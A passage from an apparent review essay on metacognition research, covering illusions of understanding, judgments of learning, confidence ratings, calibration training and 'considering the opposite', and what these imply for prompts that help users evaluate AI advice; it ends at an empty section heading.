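In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested whether feeling less knowledgeable about policies also changes people's positions on them. They asked participants to explain in detail how certain policies would work. Participants then rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Neither change occurred among people who instead listed reasons for their preferences, which suggested that trying to explain how the policies would work caused the changes.

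Other researchers could not reproduce the shift towards more moderate positions. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists two attempts, by Crawford and Ruscio in 2021 and Walker and colleagues in 2023, and records both as failures. Crawford and Ruscio ran three preregistered studies with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no less extreme and they favoured their own political side as much as before.

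The drop in felt understanding therefore replicates, but the change in attitudes does not. Explaining may even make people harder to persuade. In an MIT thesis, *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, Humiston found that a later persuasive message had less effect on people who had first tried to explain the policy. This fits poorly with the greater deference to economists that Meyers and colleagues observed. A designer who adds an explanation prompt to a chatbot can expect users to feel they know less, but cannot predict from this what they will do with the chatbot's advice.

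### Does explaining help people spot a bad explanation?

The closest test is *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025), which reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Many of the explanations in these experiments were circular, meaning they only restated what they were supposed to explain. For example, one explanation for the sparks from crushed candy was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." Another version added that "charged leptons collide", which would tell most readers nothing more.

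Jargon made the circular explanations more satisfying to readers, raising their average rating from 2.8 to 3.5. Complete explanations scored about 4.4 without jargon and 4.3 with it, so jargon roughly halved the difference between circular and complete explanations. Even invented words such as "dryholysis" had this effect. Readers apparently noticed that a plain circular explanation was missing something but assumed that the unfamiliar words supplied it, much as a chatbot user might assume that a technical phrase stands for a reason.

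Cruz and Lombrozo then tested two remedies. In one experiment, 512 people rated two circular explanations, one with jargon and one without, then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon and rated the originals again. Satisfaction fell by 0.42 points for the explanation with jargon and rose by 0.13 for the plain one, so the prompt did more than make people harsher about everything. But the plain explanation was just as empty, so its rating moved slightly in the wrong direction. The experiment included no good explanations, so it cannot show whether people became better at telling good explanations from bad ones.

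The other experiment did include good explanations. Its 1,026 participants read either circular or complete explanations, then tried to answer a follow-up question that they could get right only with information from the complete version. Afterwards, jargon did less to raise satisfaction with the circular explanations, and there was no sign of a similar change for the complete ones. This is the best evidence that such a prompt can help people tell good explanations from bad ones. However, the researchers knew what the circular explanations left out and wrote the question to target it, which a general instruction to "explain this in your own words" does not do. The circular explanations were also incomplete rather than false, so participants never had to choose between a true explanation and an equally detailed false one.

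### From search engines to AI explanations

People also overrate their knowledge when a machine can supply it. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that people who had looked up explanations online gave higher ratings to their own ability to explain unrelated things. One interpretation is that people do not clearly separate what they know from what they can easily find out. Wilson describes a related experiment in which people claimed to understand made-up phenomena better if they read that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to access. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as AI makes outside information easier to get. Both experiments measured how much people felt they knew, not whether they accepted false information.

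Chromik and colleagues applied the original procedure to AI in 2021, before chatbots were common. Their participants acted as private lenders and studied a model that predicted whether borrowers would miss a payment. The model's predictions were explained with coloured cells in a spreadsheet. Red cells marked details about the borrower that raised the predicted risk, such as a poor credit history, and blue cells marked details that lowered it. After exploring these explanations, participants wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model made its predictions, tried to predict its output for eight questions, and then saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

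Chromik and colleagues ran the study twice, once with 40 people supervised by a moderator over video call and once with 107 online workers on their own. Writing an explanation lowered the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95 in the supervised group, but only from 4.75 to 4.61 in the online group. The online drop was small enough to be chance, and about the same size as the one Meyers and colleagues saw when people merely copied text. Supervised participants spent 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 for the online workers. Chromik and colleagues concluded that explaining corrects people's sense of understanding only if they are willing to put in the effort. But the groups also differed in other ways. The supervised participants came from a university mailing list, and some may have lowered their ratings because someone was watching.

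Online workers got 2.66 of the eight test questions right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. When they saw their scores, their average rating fell from 4.63 to 3.64, a drop that writing had not produced. Taking the test without seeing the results had barely changed the rating. Ordinary users who type a quick summary of an AI's answer are more like the online workers than the supervised group, so the weaker effect among online workers is probably the better guide to what an explanation prompt would do in everyday use. Neither group had to judge whether a prediction was wrong, so even the larger drop does not measure whether people catch errors.

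*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that people felt they understood an AI's decisions better, and trusted the AI more, when such charts came with an explanation written by a language model. The increase in felt understanding statistically accounted for at least part of the increase in trust. If that link is causal, a prompt that makes people feel they understand less should also lower their trust, though not necessarily more for wrong answers than for right ones.

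### Restating an AI's argument

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to turn the heating off while they are at work in winter. The chatbot says there is no point, because the boiler will have to warm the house up again in the evening. A reflection prompt then asks the user to restate the argument step by step. They write that the house will get cold, that warming it up again will take a lot of gas, and that they will therefore save nothing. With the steps written out, a careful user has a fair chance of noticing that the chatbot never compared the gas needed to reheat the house with the gas the boiler would burn to keep it warm all day.

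Now suppose the chatbot fills the gap by adding that a house loses heat at the same rate whatever its indoor temperature, so the heat needed in the evening exactly equals the heat saved during the day. Each step now follows from the one before, and the user can restate the argument perfectly and may feel better informed. But the added premise is false, because a warm house loses heat faster than a cool one, so turning the heating off usually saves energy. Restating the argument cannot reveal this to someone who does not already know it or look it up. It could even help the user learn the false premise, since Meyers and colleagues note that explaining material often helps people learn it better than reading it twice.

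The prompt can also make people doubt a right answer. If the chatbot had said only "Turn it off, you will save money," the user would have found the same gap and might have rejected good advice. Restating an argument therefore helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only when the arguments for wrong answers have more gaps, and a fluent chatbot can make an argument for either look complete.

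The prompt is more promising for errors of omission, such as the key step that Colombatto and colleagues deleted from AI-written event plans. Researchers could test the prompt by asking half of a new group to restate each plan's steps in order before using it. They could also leave some plans complete to see whether people start finding gaps that are not there.

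## Asking people to predict how well they will do later

A reflection prompt can also be about the future, such as "Could you do this tomorrow without help?" The answer is a judgment of learning, which psychologists have studied for decades, mostly with word pairs. *Study techniques differentially influence the delayed judgment-of-learning accuracy of adolescent children* (Hughes, Taylor and Thomas, 2018) describes the usual procedure. People study pairs such as "moon – galaxy", rate how likely they are to remember the second word when they see the first, and later take the test.

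People can't directly observe how long a memory will last, so they judge by cues, mainly fluency, which is how easily they read something or bring it to mind. Fluency can mislead them. Luna, Martín-Luengo and Albuquerque (2018), in *Do delayed judgements of learning reduce metamemory illusions?*, pooled 28 experiments on one such illusion, in which people expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print, although size makes little difference to memory. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) asked people general-knowledge questions and had them predict which of their answers they would later recall. People expected to remember the answers that came to mind quickly, but they recalled more of those that had taken longer to find.

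AI answers can raise people's confidence in the moment, so an easy-to-read worked solution could well make them expect to do better later too.

### Waiting before the prediction

Researchers usually score these predictions with a correlation called gamma. They take every combination of one item that the person later remembered and one that the person forgot, and ask which of the two had the higher rating:

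G = (C − D) / (C + D)

C counts the combinations in which the remembered item had the higher rating, and D counts those in which the forgotten item did. Ties don't count. Suppose someone rated two remembered pairs at 80 and 40 and two forgotten pairs at 60 and 20. Three of the four combinations are in the right order, so gamma is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. A gamma of 0 means chance performance, and 1 means a perfect score. Gamma measures metacognitive sensitivity, so people can score well on it while overestimating how many pairs they will remember.

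In 1991 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky found that people predicted their recall more accurately if they waited a while after studying. Their participants studied word pairs, then saw only the first word of each pair and rated how sure they were that they would recall the second on a test about ten minutes later. They rated half the pairs immediately after studying them and the rest after a delay filled with other pairs. The average gamma correlation between ratings and recall was about 0.4 for the immediate ratings and about 0.9 for the delayed ones.

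The effect has held up well. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Tauber, in which gamma averaged 0.42 for immediate predictions and 0.77 for delayed ones. This means that in pairs of one remembered and one forgotten item, excluding ties, the remembered item had the higher rating about 71% of the time when predictions were immediate and 89% when they were delayed.

### Why the delay helps

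Nelson and Dunlosky's explanation was that a pair is still in short-term memory just after study. People can recall the second word at once, but this is weak evidence that they will recall it in ten minutes. *Enhanced metamemory at delays* (1997) tested this by distracting people for 2.5 to 30 seconds after they studied each pair. Even this short distraction made predictions more accurate, but a delay of four or five minutes helped more. Half a minute should clear short-term memory, so something else probably contributes.

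Delaying the prediction probably helps because people then try to retrieve the answer. Koriat and Bjork (2005) point to an experiment by Dunlosky and Nelson in which the delay helped only if people saw the first word of each pair alone, rather than both words again. Koriat and Bjork argue that learners find it hard to discount an answer that is in front of them. When the answer is hidden, people have to try to recall it, and the result is good evidence of whether they will recall it later.

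Critics objected that this search also changes the outcome. Recalling a word makes it easier to recall again, so a person who finds the word gives it a high rating and also becomes more likely to remember it later. If so, delayed predictions should improve memory as well as accuracy. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019), a review of how such questions affect people, reports that delayed predictions improved recall by only 0.08 standard deviations more than immediate ones, across 98 comparisons. This makes it unlikely that better memory explains most of the gain in accuracy, although a small average could hide larger gains for the words people retrieved. *The effect of delayed judgments of learning on retention* (2021) considers the possibility that some people rate a word without fully trying to retrieve it, for instance because they feel at once that they don't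 know it.

Delayed ratings might also seem more accurate because of how people use the scale. After a delay, people put more than half of their ratings at the very ends, whereas immediate ratings cluster in the middle. *Judgments of Learning at Delays* replicated both the greater accuracy and this shift in 1997, and used simulations to examine whether the shift could artificially produce the accuracy. More extreme ratings may make people less likely to rank two words in the wrong order by accident, but they still have to put the right words at each end.

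These findings support helping users find out what they have learned from an AI by hiding the answer, waiting a few minutes, and having them try to produce it. Asking "Do you think you could do this yourself?" while the solution is still on the screen recreates the conditions in which people predict worst.

The advice may apply less well when people only have to recognise an answer. Hughes and colleagues asked 85 children aged 11 and 12 for delayed predictions about a test with four options per question. Among those who had read the pairs twice, gamma averaged 0.16. Children who had taken a practice test made more accurate predictions. They also scored 84% on the final test, compared with 61% for those who had only read, but the groups' average predictions did not reliably differ.

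Even if people predicted perfectly how well they would do later, their predictions would not show whether an AI's answer is true. For example, a person can memorise the wrong normal range for a liver test and correctly predict that they will remember it next week.

### When asking changes the result

So far the question about future memory has served as a measurement. Asking it can also improve or worsen the performance it measures, an effect psychologists call reactivity.

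*A meta-analysis and systematic review of reactivity to judgements of learning* (Double, Birney and Walker, 2018) found that making predictions had almost no effect on memory overall. People who made predictions remembered 0.05 standard deviations more than people who did not (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.14). The effect varied with the material. Predictions improved memory for pairs of related words by 0.32 standard deviations and for lists of single words by 0.38, but made no difference for unrelated pairs or for a mixture of related and unrelated pairs.

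That analysis covered only 19 experiments. *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* (2025) combines 175 experiments with 15,079 adults and puts the overall benefit at 0.22. The benefit was 0.44 for related pairs, while memory for unrelated pairs worsened slightly, by 0.09. Researchers seem to have published positive results more readily than other results, so the true benefit may be smaller.

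One explanation is that people judge how memorable a pair is by looking for a connection between the two words, and any connection they find helps them at the test. Another explanation is that predicting makes people concentrate on the pairs they expect to remember. In one set of experiments that Double and Birney review, predictions harmed memory for unrelated pairs only when people controlled their own study time and the list also contained related pairs. Both explanations suggest the benefit depends on where the question directs people's attention, not on reflection itself.

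Some evidence in the same review is encouraging for explanation prompts. A meta-analysis of 94 studies found that saying one's thoughts aloud did not affect performance, but having to explain them improved it. However, the participants were explaining their own work on a problem and had no advice to accept or reject.

### Confidence ratings that help some people and harm others

Rating confidence after each answer can also change how well people do. In an early experiment by Double and Birney, students who rated their confidence did better on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people pick the missing piece of a visual pattern. In a second experiment, with older adults, people who already thought they were good at reasoning did better when they rated their confidence, and people who thought they were bad at it did worse. This held even after the researchers accounted for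 how well people actually reasoned.

Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, then tested whether reflection caused the effect. They gave 102 people a 12-item version of the test. After each item, one group rated how confident they were in their answer, a second rated how confident they were that two coloured squares matched, and a third rated how well the squares matched. The three groups had nearly the same average score, between 6.9 and 7.2. But self-belief, measured as the score people predicted beforehand, was more strongly linked to performance in the two groups that saw the word "confident" than in the third. One of those two groups was only judging squares, so reflecting on one's own reasoning was apparently unnecessary for the effect.

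In a second experiment, with 121 people, the researchers replaced "How confident are you" with "How likely is it". The new wording produced no reliable difference from the squares question, while the original wording again harmed people with low expectations. Double and Birney conclude that neutral wording can remedy the problem, but the direct comparison between the two wordings was not significant, and each group had only about 40 people. The effect also changed from mainly a gain for people with high expectations in the first experiment to mainly a loss for those with low expectations in the second. One word could plausibly cause the effect, but confirming this needs a larger test.

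Other experiments, for instance on general-knowledge questions, have found no effect of confidence ratings. Such questions resemble many chatbot queries more closely than visual puzzles do. Siedlecka, Litwin and Paulewicz (2025), in *Reporting Confidence Reduces the Benefits of Response Revisions*, found no sign that reporting confidence improved performance on simple perceptual and memory tasks. Reporting confidence also made people gain less from revising their answers, which is discouraging for prompts that ask people to rate their confidence and then reconsider.

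Repeated confidence ratings may even make self-assessment worse. In an experiment by Double and Birney, 89 adults with an average age of 64 solved puzzles similar to Sudoku, then estimated their overall score. Those who had rated their confidence in every answer typically misjudged their score by about 25 percentage points, compared with 19 for those who had not. The final estimates of those who gave ratings also followed their initial expectations more closely. Asking "How confident are you?" seems to have reminded people of what they already believed about themselves, so they gave less weight to how they had just performed.

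### What this means for trials of reflection prompts

To test whether a prompt improves metacognitive sensitivity, researchers have to collect confidence ratings. But asking for a rating is itself a reflection prompt, and the control group usually gives ratings too, so the trial compares one prompt with two. If giving ratings already provides some of the same benefit, the added prompt will look less effective than it would in ordinary use. If giving ratings interferes with the added prompt, the trial could overestimate or underestimate its effect.

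Asking people to judge their own performance can change how a text's appearance affects them. Double and Birney describe one study in which very small print improved recall, but only when people weren't asked for predictions. In another, a hard-to-read font affected problem-solving only when people rated their confidence, helping them on a screen and hindering them on paper.

Double and Birney recommend running an experiment both with and without the ratings. A trial of AI advice would then need four groups: no prompt or ratings, the prompt alone, ratings alone, and both. Researchers can still calculate d′ and the criterion for the groups without ratings, because these depend only on which answers people accept and reject. If the prompt improves d′ only when people also rate their confidence, it is unlikely to help in an ordinary chatbot that never asks for ratings.

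Equal averages do not prove that the ratings are harmless, since gains among self-assured people can cancel losses among the rest. Researchers should therefore measure self-confidence before the task. They should also keep the wording of the rating fixed. In the experiment that compared wordings, gamma was 0.68 for "confident" and 0.44 for "likely". If the wording differed between groups in a trial, researchers could mistake this difference for an effect of the prompt.

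### Showing people how they use an assistant

Predictions about later performance are most useful when someone wants to learn a skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested a related prompt in August 2026 with 704 adults in the UK. They practised on ten fraction arithmetic problems, saw the correct solution after each, and then took a six-problem test without AI. During practice, four of the five groups had a language-model assistant that gave hints by default and the full answer only on request.

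In two of those groups, participants read a short note after every practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and gave them something to consider. If someone had asked for the full answer, for example, the note might say that they had practised reading a solution but not producing one. The researchers told the model writing the notes not to praise, blame or recommend anything, because participants might otherwise use the assistant less just to please the researchers. A bar also showed how much of the work the assistant had done.

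One of these two groups and one of the groups without notes also had a different scoring system. A correct practice answer earned 10 points if the participant had asked for nothing or only for hints, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

| Group | Participants | Practice problems with full answer requested | Test score without AI | Average underestimate of test score (of 6) | Area under the confidence curve |
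|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| AI and notes | 144 | 13% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| AI and points | 138 | 15% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AI, notes and points | 139 | 10% | 64% | 0.55 | 0.72 |

The notes roughly halved the odds that a participant would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The absolute changes were modest. Requests for full answers fell by about 5 percentage points, or less than half a problem out of the nine that counted. Test scores rose by about 5 points, or about a third of a problem out of six.

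Both results are also borderline. The researchers planned one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction, and these gave p-values of .026 and .030. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test performance, so a two-sided test would have narrowly missed significance for both. A simpler analysis of each participant's average gave firmer support for the fall in requests but not for the rise in test scores. The group with notes alone scored only slightly higher than the group that never had an assistant, so at best the notes seem to have helped people avoid missing practice because they relied on the AI.

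The points system did not reliably reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. It did make people consult the assistant less overall.

### Better behavior without better self-knowledge

The notes did not detectably improve people's knowledge of their own ability, whether measured by the error in their predicted scores (p = .219) or by how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (p = .662).

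These measures have limits. The first averages overestimates and underestimates, which can cancel out, although the spread of errors was also similar in every group. The second excludes the 303 of 704 participants who got all six test problems right or all six wrong. Among the remaining participants with an assistant, the average area under the curve was 0.74 with notes and 0.73 without. The margin of error is roughly 0.06 either way, so a large improvement is still unlikely.

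Behavior can change without better self-knowledge because metacognition has two parts, monitoring and control. The notes recorded how much help participants had asked for, which replaced some of their own monitoring. Participants could act on that record without getting better at sensing which of their answers were right. About two-thirds of participants used the assistant at least once, with or without the notes. But after asking for a full answer, participants without the notes asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for those with the notes.

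People would then have had more practice because they did more of the work themselves, but this probably explains only part of the higher test scores. Across all the groups with an assistant, a participant who asked for full answers on 10 percentage points more of the problems had 32% lower odds of getting a test problem right. Even if the requests caused all of that difference, a 5-point fall in these requests would produce an odds ratio of only about 1.2, compared with the observed 1.51. The requests probably did not cause all of it, because people who are weaker at fractions may ask for more answers. The notes may also have led people to study the solutions more carefully, or chance may have made the effect look larger than it is.

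This trial measured learning, not whether people could detect AI errors. The researchers gave the assistant the verified solution to every problem so that any value it supplied would be correct. People who asked for the full answer missed out on practice but did not receive wrong advice, so the researchers could not calculate a hit rate. The notes also did not discuss whether the assistant was right.

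## Feedback on one's own confidence and considering the opposite

The notes in *Designing Against Deskilling* did not include feedback on how often people were right when they felt sure. Knowing this matters when their own judgment conflicts with an AI's. Psychologists have given people such feedback since at least 1980, mostly in quizzes and forecasting exercises without AI. A simpler method is to ask people why their answer could be wrong, without giving them feedback.

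### Calibration training

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 training sessions, each with 200 probability judgments followed by detailed feedback. Participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern.

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) gives figures for 12 of the trainees. Their overconfidence, the amount by which average confidence exceeded accuracy, fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0. Their calibration score, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.015 to 0.005, which means the typical gap shrank from about 12 percentage points to 7.

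Such fast learning suggests that people were mostly relabelling their feelings. The essay *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes what someone typically discovers in this kind of practice: "When I'm 80% confident, I'm right only 65% of the time." They can correct this by saying 65% whenever they feel 80% sure. If they also relabel 60% as 55%, their calibration improves, but their metacognitive sensitivity stays the same because the order of their answers from least to most certain hasn't changed.

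The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. If people had only learned what "80%" means, they should have improved on every task that used the same scale. Koriat and colleagues concluded that overconfidence also depends on how people weigh evidence about a particular subject. Someone who has corrected their confidence on history questions may therefore need a different correction for medical ones.

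Later work is somewhat more encouraging. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and feedback on calibration improved their calibration. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports that less than half an hour of general training modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students forecasting American college football. This hints that training may carry over from one topic to another, but the study was exploratory and relied on statistical matching to make the groups comparable.

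The most extensive evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to receive either less than an hour of training or none. The volunteers then spent months estimating the probability of events such as a Russian missile test before a given date. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better in each of the four years. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so it reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

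The training covered much more than confidence, including statistical models, common biases and the value of averaging independent evidence. In the final year, forecasts were more accurate when people said they had used a comparison class, which means asking how often similar events have happened before. People chose when to use this method, so it may not have caused the better forecasts, though it is a plausible cause. The method depends more on facts about the world than on introspection. A chatbot user could similarly ask how often the chatbot gets such questions right, but would need a record of its past answers.

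### Can training improve sensitivity?

In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) tried to improve people's sense of which answers were right without making them better at the task. Sixty-one people chose which of two images had brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They made 2,160 of these choices over eight training sessions. The software kept adjusting the brightness so that everyone was right about 75% of the time.

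After every 27 choices, participants received points. For 32 of them, the points depended on how difficult the images had become. For the other 29, they depended on how well confidence matched accuracy:

score = 1 − (correct − p)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the confidence rating converted to a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Carpenter and colleagues reported that feedback on confidence improved people's Brier scores compared with the other group, even on unpractised images and a memory test.

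People could have earned more points just by reporting higher confidence, without getting better at judging when they were right. Someone who is right 75% of the time would average 0.64 points per choice by always answering "low confidence" and 0.81 by always answering "high confidence". Carpenter and colleagues therefore also looked at meta-d′ divided by d′, which is meant to be independent of the overall level of confidence. They concluded that both this ratio and the overall level of confidence had changed, and that early shifts in confidence partly explained later gains in the ratio.

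Other researchers suspected that flaws in the experiment had produced the result. In their registered plan, *Role of feedback on metacognitive training*, de Gardelle, Faivre and colleagues pointed to inconsistent instructions and problems with the rewards. The scoring did treat "very low confidence" as a 0% chance of being right, although someone who guesses between two images is right half the time. In *Metacognitive Improvement*, the same team (Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues, 2022) reported a new version of the experiment that rewarded every session and made the instructions match the scoring. They found moderate evidence that the training had no effect. In such analyses, "moderate" usually means that the data are three to ten times more likely if there is no effect than if there is one.

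The corrected experiment deserves more weight, although it was not an exact copy of the original. Calibration training can clearly make people's overall level of confidence more accurate, but there is little reliable evidence that it helps them tell which answers are wrong. Even if the original result holds, it came from an experiment that took participants about five hours, far longer than most people would devote to training to use a chatbot.

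### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people become overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their answer and neglect evidence against it. In their first experiment, 68 people answered ten two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated how sure they were. They then answered ten more questions, but first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option.

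In a second experiment with a simpler task, people chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then rated their confidence. In the table below, the first figure in each pair comes from the same people when they didn't have to give reasons.

| Reasons that people wrote | People | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence (percentage points) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
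| All reasons for and against both options | 68 | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One reason for their answer | 66 | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One reason against their answer | 55 | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One reason for and one against | 68 | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

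Listing all the reasons greatly reduced overconfidence, but nearly two-thirds of the reduction came from more correct answers rather than lower confidence. The increase in correct answers was small enough to be due to chance. Higher confidence ratings also seemed to match correct answers more consistently than before, which would suggest better metacognitive sensitivity, but this could also have been due to chance.

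Writing one supporting reason made almost no difference, probably because people already think of supporting reasons without a prompt. Writing one opposing reason improved the calibration score, though the fall in overconfidence was not statistically reliable. Koriat and colleagues were surprised that writing one reason of each kind did not reliably help, and noticed that the opposing reasons in that group often just qualified the supporting ones. But the calibration score improved by 0.006 in both groups that wrote an opposing reason, and the improvement was statistically significant only in the group that wrote an opposing reason alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that asking for both kinds of reason works less well than asking for opposing reasons alone.

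Some people also found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 people who were supposed to write only opposing reasons, 11 wrote mostly or only supporting ones, and the researchers left those 11 people out of the main analysis. The improvement in calibration remained significant when they were included.

*Known Unknowns* (2015) lists considering the alternative as a successful way to reduce overconfidence, along with appointing a devil's advocate in a team. But *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports that when some lawyers wrote down reasons they might not achieve their goals in a case, their calibration did not improve.

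Chatbots often give reasons for their answers, so users may have plenty of evidence for an answer and little against it. Asking them how the answer could be wrong might correct that imbalance. But the people in these experiments started out overconfident, so lowering their confidence tended to help. If a user feels 80% sure of answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, a prompt that lowers their confidence to 70% makes their calibration worse. The prompt also won't help them tell right answers from wrong ones unless they find better objections to the wrong answers than to the right ones.

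### Predicting incomes with an AI

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make better use of AI advice when their confidence more closely matches their accuracy. Participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI, a simple statistical model called a logistic regression, was right in 15 of the 20 cases.

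In Study 1, 94 people made a prediction, rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction and made a final decision. People with a larger calibration error showed more overreliance (a correlation of 0.343) and more underreliance (0.404). Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that poor calibration caused either problem. They counted any wrong final decision as overreliance if the AI was wrong and as underreliance if the AI was right. Someone who is bad at predicting incomes but feels sure would have a large calibration error and also make many wrong final decisions, so differences in skill could produce both correlations.

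Study 2 compared three ways of improving calibration, without any AI. Its 241 participants each made 20 predictions in one of four groups:

- **Imagining the opposite (57 people).** Before rating their confidence, participants named features of the profile that pointed to the other answer and gave the most likely reason they could be wrong.
- **Betting (67 people).** Participants could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction. They won that amount if they were right and lost it if they were wrong.
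- **Feedback (55 people).** Participants first made 20 extra predictions. After each one, they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.
- **Control (62 people).** Participants only made predictions and rated their confidence.

All three methods raised accuracy compared with the control group, but only imagining the opposite and feedback reduced the calibration error. Some of that reduction may come from the higher accuracy. If someone is always 80% sure and improves from 70% to 75% correct, their calibration error falls from 0.10 to 0.05, although their confidence hasn't changed.

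Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed to improve calibration because losing coins was not motivating enough. Ten coins were worth only five cents. The payment rule may have been a bigger problem. Anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong could expect to earn most by betting all 10 coins, so the rule didn't reward working out whether they were 60% or 90% sure. Carpenter and colleagues' scoring rule did reward working this out, because the best rating depended on how likely the person was to be right.

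The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the opposite and feedback groups rated theirs. A survey asking users whether their confidence was justified would therefore have favoured the group that received no help. People who imagined the opposite also found the task more complex and mentally demanding than the other groups did. Partly for this reason, Ma and colleagues used only feedback in their final study, so they did not test how imagining the opposite affects people's use of AI advice.

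### Following whoever is more confident

In Study 3, 57 people received the feedback training and 60 did not. Both groups then predicted incomes with the AI, which displayed its confidence in each prediction. The training reduced calibration error and underreliance but did not reliably reduce overreliance. Each person saw only about five wrong AI predictions, so the study would easily have missed a moderate change in overreliance.

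People who had received feedback were also more likely to go with whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but increased them when that confidence was misleading.

Suppose a participant is 70% sure that a person earns more than $50,000, and the AI predicts that the person earns less. The participant switches to the AI's answer if the AI is 90% confident but keeps their own if it is 60% confident. The table shows what happens if participants follow this rule whenever they disagree with the AI, using the mix of cases from Study 1, on which Ma and colleagues modelled Study 3.

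| AI's average confidence | AI's prediction | Cases (of 20) | Participant follows | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | 9 | The AI | Right |
| 90% | Wrong | 1 | The AI | Wrong |
| 60% | Right | 6 | Themselves | Wrong |
| 60% | Wrong | 4 | Themselves | Right |

In 7 of the 20 cases, the AI's confidence is misleading because it is confident but wrong or unsure but right. A participant who follows the rule always gets these cases wrong. People who pay less attention to the AI's confidence get some of them right by luck, because they sometimes stick with their own answer or switch for other reasons. If feedback makes people apply the rule more consistently, they lose these successes but make fewer errors in the other 13 cases.

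The rule is still sensible. Suppose the participant and the AI make their mistakes independently, and each is right as often as their confidence suggests. When the participant is 70% sure and disagrees with an AI that is 60% sure, the participant is right about 61% of the time. If the AI is instead 90% sure, it is right about 79% of the time. Better self-calibration helps people decide which source to follow, but it cannot help them recognize when a usually reliable AI is confidently wrong.

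This matters more for chatbots, whose users normally see only fluent text. A user who goes with whichever answer sounds more certain, their own or the chatbot's, would accept most of the chatbot's answers, including the wrong ones. Showing a reliable confidence score for each answer could help, but the user would be relying on the score rather than on better self-knowledge.

### Practice with known answers

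The benefits in Study 3 may have come from practice at the task rather than from feedback on confidence. The trained group made 20 extra predictions and saw the correct answer each time, so they also had a chance to learn which jobs and levels of education go with higher incomes. Even before they saw the AI's advice, they were right 78% of the time, which was better than the untrained group and slightly better than the AI.

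That extra skill could explain the fall in underreliance, because people who already have the right answer have no reason to reject the AI when it is also right. When Ma and colleagues considered only cases where a participant's first prediction differed from the AI's, the trained group's final decisions were not reliably more accurate than the untrained group's. The trained group's final accuracy was also not reliably higher than its accuracy before the advice, so there is little sign that training helped people benefit more from the AI.

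Practice with known answers cannot explain every result in the paper, because in Study 2 people who bet or imagined the opposite also became more accurate without ever seeing the answers. Betting or imagining the opposite may have made them think more carefully. But to show that feedback on confidence improves the use of AI advice, researchers would need to compare it with the same amount of practice and the same answers, without the comments on confidence.

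*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, a study of when people set reminders, separates these components better. One group received no intervention, a second predicted how well they would do, and a third made predictions and then learned how well they had done. A fourth was also told whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. The same design could work for AI advice, and would separate the effect of making predictions from that of feedback. This matters because rating one's own performance can change that performance, and everyone in the studies by Ma and colleagues rated their confidence on every case.

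### A tutorial that showed people their mistakes

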